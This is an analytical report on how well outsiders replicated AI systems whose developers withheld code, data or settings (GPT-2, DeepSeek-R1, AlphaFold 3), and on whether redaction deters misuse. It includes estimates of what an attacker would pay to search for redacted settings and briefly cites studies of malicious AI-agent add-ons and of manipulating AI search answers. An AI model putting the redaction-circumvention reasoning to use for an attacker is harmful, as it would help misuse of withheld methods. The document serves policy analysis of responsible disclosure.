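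Gokaslan and Cohen had to do more to reconstruct the training data. OpenAI had said that it used web pages linked on Reddit if the link had received at least three points from other users, but it gave few details about how it cleaned them. Gokaslan and Cohen collected pages in much the same way, then removed Wikipedia, non-English text, near-duplicates and anything shorter than 128 tokens. When they later looked at a sample of the original data that OpenAI had released, they found documents as short as 40 tokens and none longer than 1,024, whereas their own dataset had no upper limit on document length. They tried several times to ask GPT-2's developers about the model and its evaluation, without success, and an OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that the researcher they had contacted "gets a lot of email".

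Their model nevertheless had perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told WIRED that, judging by the figures, the model seemed slightly less powerful than the original.

Comparing the two attempts shows roughly which missing detail did the most harm. Neither Leahy nor the Brown students knew how OpenAI had cleaned its data, and the students guessed wrong about OpenAI's document length without much harm. The clearest difference is that the students started from code and settings that another group had already used successfully, while Leahy put together his own. That points to the training set-up as the main problem, which was also Leahy's diagnosis. But these are only two models, and their data differed as well.

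By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had released a full-size model. NVIDIA had trained a version more than five times as large. In November, OpenAI released the 1.5-billion-parameter model. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse and acknowledged that motivated people could replicate such models anyway. Withholding the largest model also had less effect than it had once seemed to, because the next largest was already public and readers rated its text almost as credible (6.72 out of 10, compared with 6.91).

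AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, treats the Brown replication as proof that a skilled bad actor could have rebuilt GPT-2 before defenders were ready. The replication does show that the withheld details were not a serious obstacle for two capable students. It is weaker evidence of how soon a bad actor could have done the same, because OpenAI had already released a model half the size by the time the students succeeded, and they depended on free computing from Google. Needing free computing from Google was a weak barrier, though, because Leahy got it without a formal application.

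Computing power was probably a larger barrier than the missing information. The replication cost about as much as the original training run, which Willison (2026) puts at roughly $43,000 (32 chips for a week at $8 an hour each). By January 2026, training a model that scored slightly higher than GPT-2 on a standard set of tests took three hours and cost about $73, nearly 600 times less money. Better chips account for some of that drop, and training methods published since then account for some of it too.

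OpenAI did not release the training data or training code even after it released the full model, so the Brown students' reconstruction of the data, OpenWebText, became a standard resource. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), people downloaded it about 1.2 million times in February 2023, more than any other dataset on Hugging Face.

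### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, along with a paper describing how it had trained the model. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) report in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* that DeepSeek did not release the training data or the settings for the two kinds of training it used, imitation of worked solutions and reinforcement learning.

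DeepSeek had also tried its reinforcement learning method on a smaller public model, Qwen2.5-32B. The trained model scored 47% on AIME 2024, the 30-problem mathematics test. Anyone could download Qwen2.5-32B, so other groups could test whether DeepSeek's description was enough to reproduce the improvement.

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes the best-known attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's results. The team's first run used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm DeepSeek had described, and scored only 30%. In March, about two months after DeepSeek released R1, the team reported 50% after making several changes to the algorithm, with half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used.

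GRPO is a simplified form of PPO, whose code-level details caused so much trouble in robot simulations. It has no value network to predict rewards. Instead, the model answers each problem several times, and the program compares the answers with each other:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

In the DAPO experiments, the model wrote 16 answers to each problem and received a reward of 1 for each correct answer and −1 for each wrong one. If four are correct, the average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

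Yu and colleagues added their changes one at a time, keeping the earlier ones.

| Version | AIME 2024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% | |
| + Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36% | 6 |
| + Raise the upper clipping limit | 38% | 2 |
| + Penalise very long answers gradually | 41% | 3 |
| + Give every token equal weight | 42% | 1 |
| + Replace problems with all answers right or all wrong | 50% | 8 |
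| DeepSeek's result | 47% | |

During training, the program stops any answer that reaches a maximum length and, by default, penalizes it. This can teach the model to avoid good reasoning, because it may have been reasoning correctly when it ran out of room. Leaving these answers out of training fixed this and made training much more stable.

Yu and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit from the usual 0.2 to 0.28 and left the lower one unchanged, which kept the model from settling on one approach too early. With a limit of 0.2, training doesn't reward raising a token's probability from 1% to above 1.2% in one round of updates. For a token at 90%, the limit is 108%, so it has no effect because a probability can't exceed 100%. Likely tokens therefore become almost certain while unlikely ones barely rise, and the model's answers to a problem soon look nearly identical. After ten rounds at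 the higher limit, a token that started at 1% would reach about 12% instead of 6%.

The penalty is gradual, so the model starts losing points before its answer reaches the length limit. An answer of up to 16,384 tokens loses nothing. Beyond that, the penalty grows steadily to a full point at 20,480 tokens, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point.

Equal weighting gives every token the same influence, however long the answer it belongs to. Plain GRPO averages within each answer first and then across answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer has a hundredth of the influence of a token in a 100-token answer. The model then learns too little from good long answers and isn't corrected enough for rambling ones. Yu and colleagues instead averaged over all tokens together. This added only a point to the score, but they found that it made training more stable.

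The largest gain came from replacing problems that the model answered correctly all 16 times or incorrectly all 16 times. The answers to such a problem all get the same score, which equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. As the model improves, it gets all 16 answers right on more problems, which leaves fewer useful examples in each batch. Yu and colleagues discarded problems with identical scores and kept drawing new ones until the batch was full.

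The individual gains are less certain than the total. Each change was added to the earlier ones, so a different order might have given different gains. The table also has only one score per version, averaged over 32 attempts at the test. Averaging reduces random variation in the model's answers but not between training runs. The steps of one to three points may therefore be partly noise, as may the three-point lead over DeepSeek, but noise is much less likely to explain the rise from 30% to 50%.

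Yu and colleagues suggest that the R1 paper may have omitted critical training details. Their results don't show what those details were, because they reached a similar score with their own method, and DeepSeek may have done something quite different. They also used their own data, about 17,000 problems rewritten so that every answer is a whole number. This keeps the program that checks the answers from rejecting a correct one written in an unexpected form. For example, a problem whose answer was 11 − 2√6 now asks for the sum of 11, 2 and 6. Yu and colleagues did not measure how much this helped.

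Other groups scored above 47% from the same starting model with different methods. Zhang and colleagues list Open-Reasoner-Zero, which used PPO and 129,000 problems, at 48.1%, and three other methods at 48.8%, 50.0% and 60.4%. Two of those three came from ByteDance, so the attempts were not all independent. Still, it seems unlikely that one secret trick separated DeepSeek from other groups. A replicator can replace a missing detail with anything that works as well, and in this case there were several substitutes.

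The missing imitation data was even easier to replace. DeepSeek had trained a set of small models on 800,000 examples, generated largely by R1, and kept those examples private. But it had released R1, so other groups could use it to generate new ones.

| Training examples | Number | Starting model (32 billion parameters) | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own | 800,000 | Qwen2.5 base | 72.6% |
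| AM | 1.4 million | Qwen2.5 base | 72.7% |
| Light-R1 | about 79,000 | Qwen2.5 Instruct | 73.0% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | Qwen2.5 Instruct | 68.0% |
| LIMO | 817 | Qwen2.5 Instruct | 57.1% |

The Instruct version had already received some further training, which gave those projects a head start. Of the imitation projects that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, only Light-R1 and LIMO explicitly reported removing test problems from their data, so some of the other scores may be inflated. AM's result is the most comparable to DeepSeek's, and the two are practically identical.

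None of the replications in the survey trained a model of R1's full size from DeepSeek's own base model. Skywork-OR1, a much smaller model, scored 79.7% to R1's 79.8%, but its developers started from a model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's solutions. The evidence therefore shows that others could rebuild the method on a smaller scale, often using what DeepSeek had released. Yu and colleagues don't give a cost for their work, but every round of their training generated 8,192 answers of up to 20,480 tokens each, more than most university budgets allow.

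### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and how they bind to other molecules, such as DNA and potential drugs. Google DeepMind published it in *Nature* in May 2024 with detailed pseudocode but without the code or trained weights. Scientists could use it only through a website, which limited them to ten predictions a day and restricted the molecules they could enter. Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) reports that one of the paper's reviewers repeatedly asked for the code and never received it. In a protest letter, scientists predicted that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months. More than 1,000 scientists signed the letter, according to GEN.

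That was about right. Chai-1, from an American company, and then Boltz-1 had both appeared by November 2024. Boltz-1's developers committed to releasing their training code and data as well as the weights. ByteDance built another model, Protenix. DeepMind had promised an open version soon after the protests, and in November it released the code for non-commercial use and made the weights available to academics on request.

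At first, the new models performed almost as well as AlphaFold 3. EMBL-EBI, a European bioinformatics institute, notes in its training course that even the later Boltz-2 lags slightly behind, particularly in predicting how antibodies bind to their targets. Tamarind Bio, a company that runs such models for customers, reports in *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* that newer models now do better than AlphaFold 3 in its own tests. It adds that many earlier claims to have matched AlphaFold 3 did not hold up when others checked them.

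These comparisons cover finished models, so they don't show which missing detail delayed the developers most. The cost of these models is also unclear, but an earlier project gives a sense of scale. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that OpenFold, an open replication of AlphaFold begun in 2021, needed computing power worth millions of dollars. Drug companies helped pay for it because they didn't want to depend on Google.

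### Security and commercial motives

GPT-2 is the only clear case of developers withholding details to prevent misuse. DeepMind initially said that its AlphaFold 3 website balanced access for researchers against commercial interests, according to a *Nature* news report quoted by Human Progress. Its sister company Isomorphic Labs was already using AlphaFold 3 to look for drugs. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief told Retraction Watch that the journal considers biosecurity, among other factors, when deciding whether authors may withhold code. DeepMind never explicitly gave biosecurity as a reason, according to an essay published by ASBMB, a US biochemistry society.

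We can only infer DeepSeek's motive. It released R1's weights, which someone would need most to misuse the model, and withheld the data and settings, which mainly help others train a rival model. That fits commercial caution better than fear of misuse. DeepSeek may also have left out some details by accident. Yu and colleagues write in one place that DeepSeek concealed the details and in another that it may have omitted them.

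Concern about misuse is hard to accept as the whole reason even OpenAI withheld details. Once OpenAI had released the full model, keeping the training data and code private offered little extra protection against fake news or spam.

Whether withholding details succeeds depends on the developer's motive. A company that wants a head start may be satisfied if its rivals need six months to catch up. A developer who fears misuse has a harder task, because once one group publishes a working copy, everyone has access to it. Judged by when a working copy became public, withholding GPT-2 worked for at most six months, though OpenAI had sought only a delay.

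All three developers explained the main idea of their method but withheld code, data, settings or weights. These cases therefore show how well outsiders can fill such gaps when they already know the approach, but not how well they can replicate a paper that leaves out the main idea.

### Abandoned attempts and known targets

People rarely announce that they tried to rebuild a system and gave up, so the successful attempts are much better known. Solaiman and colleagues report that OpenAI tried to follow the replications of GPT-2 but was largely unable to find out how they were going. Leahy's failure is public mainly because he had already announced a success and a release date. Surveys such as Zhang and colleagues' can include only projects whose developers published something, so they would miss a team that got stuck partway and moved on without publishing.

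The public record is missing some successes too. The groups that told OpenAI they had replicated GPT-2 had not released full-size models, and a company that rebuilds a rival's system has good reason to keep quiet. So these cases can't be used to calculate a success rate, or even to tell whether the public record makes replication look more or less successful than it was. They do show that withholding the details did not prevent replication, and they give an upper limit on how long the fastest public replication took.

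That limit applies to systems whose developers had announced that they worked. Replicators therefore knew that a solution existed, which gave them a good reason to spend $50,000 or several months on an attempt. Raff suspected that he worked harder on papers when he was confident the result was real.

Replicators also used the published scores to recognize when something was wrong. Yu and colleagues knew that their 30% was poor because DeepSeek had reported 47% from the same starting model. Without that figure, they might reasonably have concluded that 30% was about the best reinforcement learning could do with a model of that size. Leahy likewise learned that his model was weak by comparing it with GPT-2's published results. Replication might have taken much longer if a developer had also kept the result secret, but none of the three cases tests this.

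## What does this evidence imply for deliberate redaction?

Raff failed to reproduce 36% of the papers he tried, and the best AI agent that Salunkhe and colleagues tested failed on 85% of the papers without code. These figures don't measure the chance that redacting a paper would stop an attacker, meaning anyone who wants to use the result to cause harm. The replicators were filling gaps that authors had left by accident, they were trying to match a published number, and many of them had a deadline. An attacker's situation differs in ways that make some gaps easier to fill and others harder.

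### Why redaction may protect less than the failure rates suggest

Replicators usually had to match the published result, whereas an attacker needs only a method that works. Of the 33 papers that came with code and data but no trained weights, DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched the target number for nine and got at least a partial result for 22. Some of those partial results may be useless in practice, so the number of working methods is probably between nine and 22. Raff's own versions occasionally performed better than the originals. A replication that fails only because of how it was scored, like the imagined copy of LLaMA-65B, would be as useful to an attacker as the original.

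Gundersen's team, which had 40 hours per paper, and most of the AI agents also stopped much sooner than a determined attacker might. A failure after 40 hours shows only that the gap takes longer than that to fill, so the missing detail may only delay a patient attacker.

Readers of a redacted paper still learn that the method works, and usually roughly how. As with DAPO, knowing that a good result is possible gives people a reason to keep searching. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) points out that a range of groups may be able to rebuild a model from a paper, while very few outside the research community could have had the original idea. Redacting a few settings doesn't remove that idea, which is the most valuable part of the paper for those groups.

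Failure rates also describe single attempts, but a redacted method stops being secret as soon as one group rebuilds it and publishes. If ten groups each had an independent 15% chance of rebuilding a method, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. Real groups tend to get stuck in the same places, so the true figure would be lower, though still well above 15%.

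### Why deliberate gaps may be harder to fill

Accidental omissions include many details that hardly matter, such as seeds. An author who redacts on purpose can choose the detail that matters most. To find it, the author can remove or change one component of the working program at a time and measure how far performance falls.

Redacting a detail will block replication only if the detail has a large effect and is hard to guess or replace. Normalising observations is often crucial for simulated robots, but an experienced programmer would probably try it without being told, and the DAPO team found substitutes for whatever DeepSeek had left out. Authors who rely on intuition could also easily redact the wrong detail, as many researchers misjudged how much clipping matters in PPO.

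A better test would be to give the redacted paper to people who have never seen the original and see how much of the work they can replicate. Using AI agents instead of people makes this affordable, although an agent released a year later may succeed where today's fails. None of the replication studies tested redaction this way.

Authors who redact details can also decline to answer questions about them, and such answers probably helped in Raff's study. Details left out by accident can often be found elsewhere, such as in a settings file or an earlier paper by the same group. A careful author can remove a detail from all of these places, but missing one would undo the redaction.

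The replicators were mostly trained researchers. Many attackers have less skill and can't openly ask for help, so a gap that delayed Raff by a month might stop them. Redaction will therefore probably work better against less skilled attackers than against a well-funded, persistent group.

### What a search for missing settings would cost

Suppose, for illustration, that an author withholds five settings and an attacker can narrow each one down to four plausible values. If the settings interact fully, the best value of each depends on all the others, so the attacker may have to test every combination, which takes 4⁵, or 1,024, runs. If the settings don't interact, the attacker can tune one at a time, which takes 5 × 4, or 20, runs.

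| Cost of one run | 1,024 runs (settings interact fully) | 20 runs (one setting at a time) |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $51,200 | $1,000 |
| $100,000 | $102.4 million | $2 million |

Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. In PPO, for example, reward scaling interacts with the clipping of value updates. If two of the settings interact and the other three don't, the search takes 16 runs for the pair and 12 for the rest, or 28 in total.

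The figure of 1,024 runs is also a worst case, in which only one combination works and the attacker tries it last. With one working combination, a search in random order takes about 512 runs on average. If 50 of the 1,024 combinations work well enough, it takes about 20. An attacker who will accept a rough version may therefore need about as few runs as if the settings did not interact, even when they do.

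If correct settings succeed only some of the time, as in Matthew Rahtz's reinforcement learning project, the attacker may have to test every combination three times, which would triple the cost. The calculation also assumes that the attacker knows which settings are missing. If the paper leaves out a code-level detail that the attacker has never thought of, searching the five known settings won't find it. A conscientious author therefore faces a difficult choice, because listing the redactions is fair to honest readers but also shows attackers where to look.

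Small-scale trials can greatly reduce an attacker's costs. Testing all 1,024 combinations on a small model at $50 each, then running the five most promising at full scale for $100,000 each, would cost $551,200. That is about half of one percent of the $102.4 million needed to test every combination at full scale. Honest researchers also rely on small experiments. At $2 an hour, the 96-hour limit that Salunkhe and colleagues set comes to $192 per paper.

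The approach fails if the best settings for a small model are wrong for a large one. Some methods also look worse in small trials than they are. For example, someone who tested the image-matching method FastAP only with small batches might have discarded it.

**AI agents** reduce the cost of labour. If a person paid $50 an hour spends two hours preparing and checking each run, 1,024 runs cost $102,400 in wages, twice the cost of computing at $50 a run. An average attempt by Salunkhe and colleagues' agents cost about $12 in total, so 1,024 attempts would cost about $12,300. But an agent that sets up a run incorrectly may reject the right combination. If it sets up half its runs correctly, it needs four tries at each combination for a 94% chance of at least one valid test, which raises the cost to about $49,000.

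Agents may save more by guessing better, because they were trained on a great deal of published code that shows which values other researchers use. If that narrows each setting from four plausible values to two, the full search falls from 1,024 runs to 32, which would cost $1,600 at the lower price and $3.2 million at the higher one. The Brown students who rebuilt GPT-2 did something similar by hand when they took nearly all their hyperparameters from Grover.

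Withholding settings therefore adds little protection when a run is cheap. When a run costs $100,000, most attackers may be unable to afford a search for the settings, but many of them couldn't afford even one run.

### Which details are worth withholding?

The table compares six kinds of detail by how much omitting each one hinders replication and what honest readers lose without it. "Evaluation targets" covers the published scores, the test set and the evaluation code. An asterisk marks an inference that no study has tested directly.

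| Detail withheld | Evidence that its absence blocks replication | How others fill the gap | What honest readers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seeds | Weak: all four papers with unreported seeds replicated in the 22-paper study | Run the method with several new seeds | The exact numbers, but little else if the paper reports the spread between runs* |
| Hyperparameters | Moderate: 72% success with them and 38% without in the 255-paper study, but no such gap in the 22-paper study | Search, or copy values from similar work | Time, and the means to check whether the authors tuned rival methods fairly |
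| Code-level details | Strong in deep reinforcement learning, where ablations isolate their effects; less evidence elsewhere | Read related programs, or find a substitute | An accurate idea of why the method works |
| Data and its preparation | Mixed: replication failed for all five papers with a mismatched dataset, but outsiders replaced the private data behind GPT-2 and R1 | Collect similar data, or generate it with a released model | The means to check for errors, bias or overlap with the test set* |
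| Source code | Fairly strong: 86% success with code and 33% without, though the papers differed | Rewrite it from the text, increasingly with AI agents | Time, and the means to find mismatches between paper and program |
| Evaluation targets | Strong for confirming a score, weak for building a working method* | Use another public test and compare with a model whose score is known | The means to check the main claim |

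Seeds and evaluation targets are poor candidates for redaction. Withholding seeds protects almost nothing. Withholding evaluation targets would make an attacker's search for the missing details harder, since the attacker could not tell how close each trial came to the target, but it would also remove readers' main reason to believe the paper.

Code-level details look like the best candidates to redact, provided that the author has tested which ones matter and no easy substitute exists. But an author can't hide a code-level detail, or a hyperparameter in a settings file, while releasing the program or file that contains it. Redacting either usually means withholding part of the code too, so honest readers lose that code as well as the detail.

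### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

Even a redaction that works can do harm if it keeps defenders from learning about a threat. Shevlane and Dafoe, then both at the University of Oxford, set out a framework for comparing how much publication helps attackers and defenders. For each group, they consider whether its members would have acquired the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. For defenders, they also consider whether a fix exists, how many more people would work on one after publication, and how hard it would be to put in place.

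The case for publication is stronger for software flaws than for flaws in locks. A company can often write a software fix within weeks and send it to every user automatically, and attackers have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. By contrast, in 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, and building owners would have had to replace their locks one by one.

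Shevlane and Dafoe argue that misuse of AI often resembles the lock case because it exploits ordinary social habits. They cite criminals who used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. People rely on a familiar voice to tell who is calling, and no software update can change that. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They don't count the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress, so their conclusion isn't enough to decide whether to publish.

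They also say that a publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Code helps less skilled attackers most, because skilled ones can rebuild it from the paper. Trained weights help those who can't afford to train the model themselves. The replication results fit this account, since people and agents both succeeded much more often when they had code.

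Withholding code probably gives less protection than it did in 2020, because a person who could not have turned a paper into a program then can now ask an AI agent to try. The agent will often fail, but trying again takes little effort.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common defence of publication that another group will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow. If every group decides that holding back is pointless, a dangerous method will become public even when most researchers would prefer that it didn't. The Brown students published their copy of GPT-2 partly to show that a malicious group could easily replicate the model too.

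### When redaction is justified, and who decides

Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) gives the most direct guidance on redaction. The Partnership, a coalition of companies, universities and non-profit groups, recommends that conferences send high-risk papers to a separate panel of experts from several fields. The panel would look for a way to publish the work in some form, which could mean redacting parts of it, releasing it in stages or restricting the code to vetted people. The Partnership would reserve redaction and staged release for rare cases where the risks outweigh the benefits of open publication.

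It also warns that outsiders find it hard to distinguish real concern about misuse from a wish to protect trade secrets. Some evidence suggests this is a common problem. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents for offensive security research, and 27 of them withheld the source code or prompts. Only 12 of those 27 acknowledged that the work could be misused, compared with 19 of the other 27, which released the material. Many of the researchers who withheld material may have done so out of habit, lack of time or commercial interest. Requiring papers to state what is missing and why would at least let reviewers judge the reason.

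The Partnership cautions reviewers against relying only on the risks that authors describe, since authors would then have a reason to describe fewer. It also wants authors to report how much computing they used. This helps replicators plan and helps reviewers estimate what an attacker would need. Such reporting is still uncommon. Salunkhe and colleagues could take their estimates of the necessary computing directly from only 20 of their 100 papers.

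Panels may redact too much as well as too little. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), James Diggans of the DNA synthesis company Twist Bioscience recalled that reviewers of a report on biosecurity screening had widely varying opinions, depending on their tolerance for risk. He said the most cautious reviewers can have outsized influence when authors keep removing material until every reviewer is satisfied. He asked for more formal norms about what counts as a significant hazard.

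### The case for openness

Advocates of open science worry most about errors that nobody can find. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls for "extreme transparency" in AI safety research, with datasets, saved versions of models and evaluation programs public from the start. It argues that secrecy is a hazard in safety-critical work, and notes that established engineering standards require evidence that others can fully review.

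Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams give the example of a 2010 economics paper, which reported that growth falls sharply once a country's debt passes a certain level. Governments used the paper to support spending cuts. Researchers who later tried to replicate it found missing data and calculation errors, and a corrected analysis showed no such general pattern. If its authors had deliberately withheld the data, the errors might have gone unnoticed for longer.

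Secrecy can also slow defenders. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) found that 36% of a sample of peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology had no usable public code. Without code, defenders must first rebuild the attack, and the paper warns that malicious users may benefit from the delay. That argument is strongest when attackers already have the method or can rebuild it faster than defenders, because otherwise the missing code delays both sides.

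Few advocates of openness want everything public. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told the National Academies workshop that researchers should practise "open science by default" and control access only for very specific reasons. Coakley and colleagues accept that authors may have good reasons to withhold code and data, but want sharing to be the normal expectation. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that the conference set such standards without forcing the release of anything dangerous. It argues that in most of machine learning, more consequential claims come with stronger expectations of disclosure, but that the opposite is often true for safety claims about the most advanced AI systems, a problem it calls an "evidential inversion".

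Calls for restraint have also become fairly narrow. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), on AI systems that carry out research, supports proportionate limits on releasing "exceptionally dangerous procedural information" but opposes restrictions on whole fields and warns that excessive secrecy can obstruct independent safety research. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of an AI system could be sensitive to share, whereas some research on assessing such abilities is an area of mutual interest. Advocates of restraint and advocates of openness therefore agree about most papers, and disagree mainly about how many exceptions to make and who should approve them.

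Some authors now publish their findings but not their tools. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) measures how people can influence the answers of AI search engines by posting material online, but withholds the templates for generating such posts. It argues that companies already sell this service, so the measurements will help defenders more than manipulators, who can buy the know-how. Shevlane and Dafoe's test is whether attackers would have the knowledge anyway, and here it seems they would. Withholding the tool suits results that readers can understand without it, but would work less well for a paper whose main contribution is the tool.

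### Managed access in practice

Managed access is meant to keep details from attackers while still allowing independent checks. Carter and Butchello (2026) make the fullest recent case for it in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit. They would fully release only the lowest-risk tools and ask for stronger proof of a user's legitimacy as the risk rises. Their main reason is that a developer can't take back a full model once it is public, and users can remove its safeguards and pass it on.

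Carter and Butchello treat code, training data and weights separately. The code alone may be enough for reviewers to judge what is new about a method. With the code and the data, a competent user can train an equivalent model, so withholding only the weights protects a model only if the training is too expensive for an attacker. With the code and the weights, a user has the full capability immediately. As a compromise, Carter and Butchello often prefer to let people use the model through an online interface, so that the developer can watch for misuse. Other researchers can then test the model's outputs but can't check how the developer trained it.

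The best-known recent example is *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), which examined the software that DNA synthesis companies use to screen orders for dangerous sequences. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team found weaknesses, worked confidentially with companies and biosecurity organisations on fixes, and delayed publication until the fixes were in wide use. The team followed the practice for disclosing software flaws, which was possible because the companies could update their screening.

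The team then had to decide what to publish. Some of the experts it consulted wanted full transparency so that others could reproduce the work, and others urged restraint. The team settled on managed access through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation:

- The team sorted the data and code into tiers by how dangerous they could be.
- A researcher who wants access tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do.
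- A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and an approved researcher signs an agreement that includes confidentiality terms.
- Material can become public if the risk declines, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes.

Microsoft believes no leading journal had formally accepted such an arrangement before. It also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely, which few university groups could afford.

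Smaller projects have simpler systems for sharing withheld material. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a study of malicious add-ons for AI agents, released its detection program but withheld the addresses of confirmed examples. Researchers can ask the authors for the full samples if they give a verifiable professional email address, explain their purpose and promise not to redistribute the files. *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of how AI models respond to risky biomedical questions, keeps its most sensitive prompts and answers private. Under its policy, approved researchers may receive only the minimum they need.

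When authors run a sharing scheme themselves, they may not reply, as Raff often found, and they change jobs or lose interest over the years. A promise to share details on request may gradually become a permanent redaction, which is a good reason to give the material to an institution.

Managed access costs money, however. Carter and Butchello interviewed people who had set it up or considered it, and those at small organisations mentioned hosting and legal fees. Someone also has to verify each user. Many journals and funders require open data and tools, so authors may have to negotiate an exception before publishing. Scientists in other countries may not trust a platform run by an American government body. One interviewee added that some scientists may not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

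Managed access also changes who can check a result. An approved team can rerun the original program, which avoids most of the difficulties of reproducing it independently. But the students and volunteers who did much of the replication work in machine learning might not qualify, and a confidentiality agreement could make it harder to publish evidence that a result is wrong. An access scheme could reduce the second problem by guaranteeing approved researchers the right to publish whether the result held up, even when they can't publish the details.
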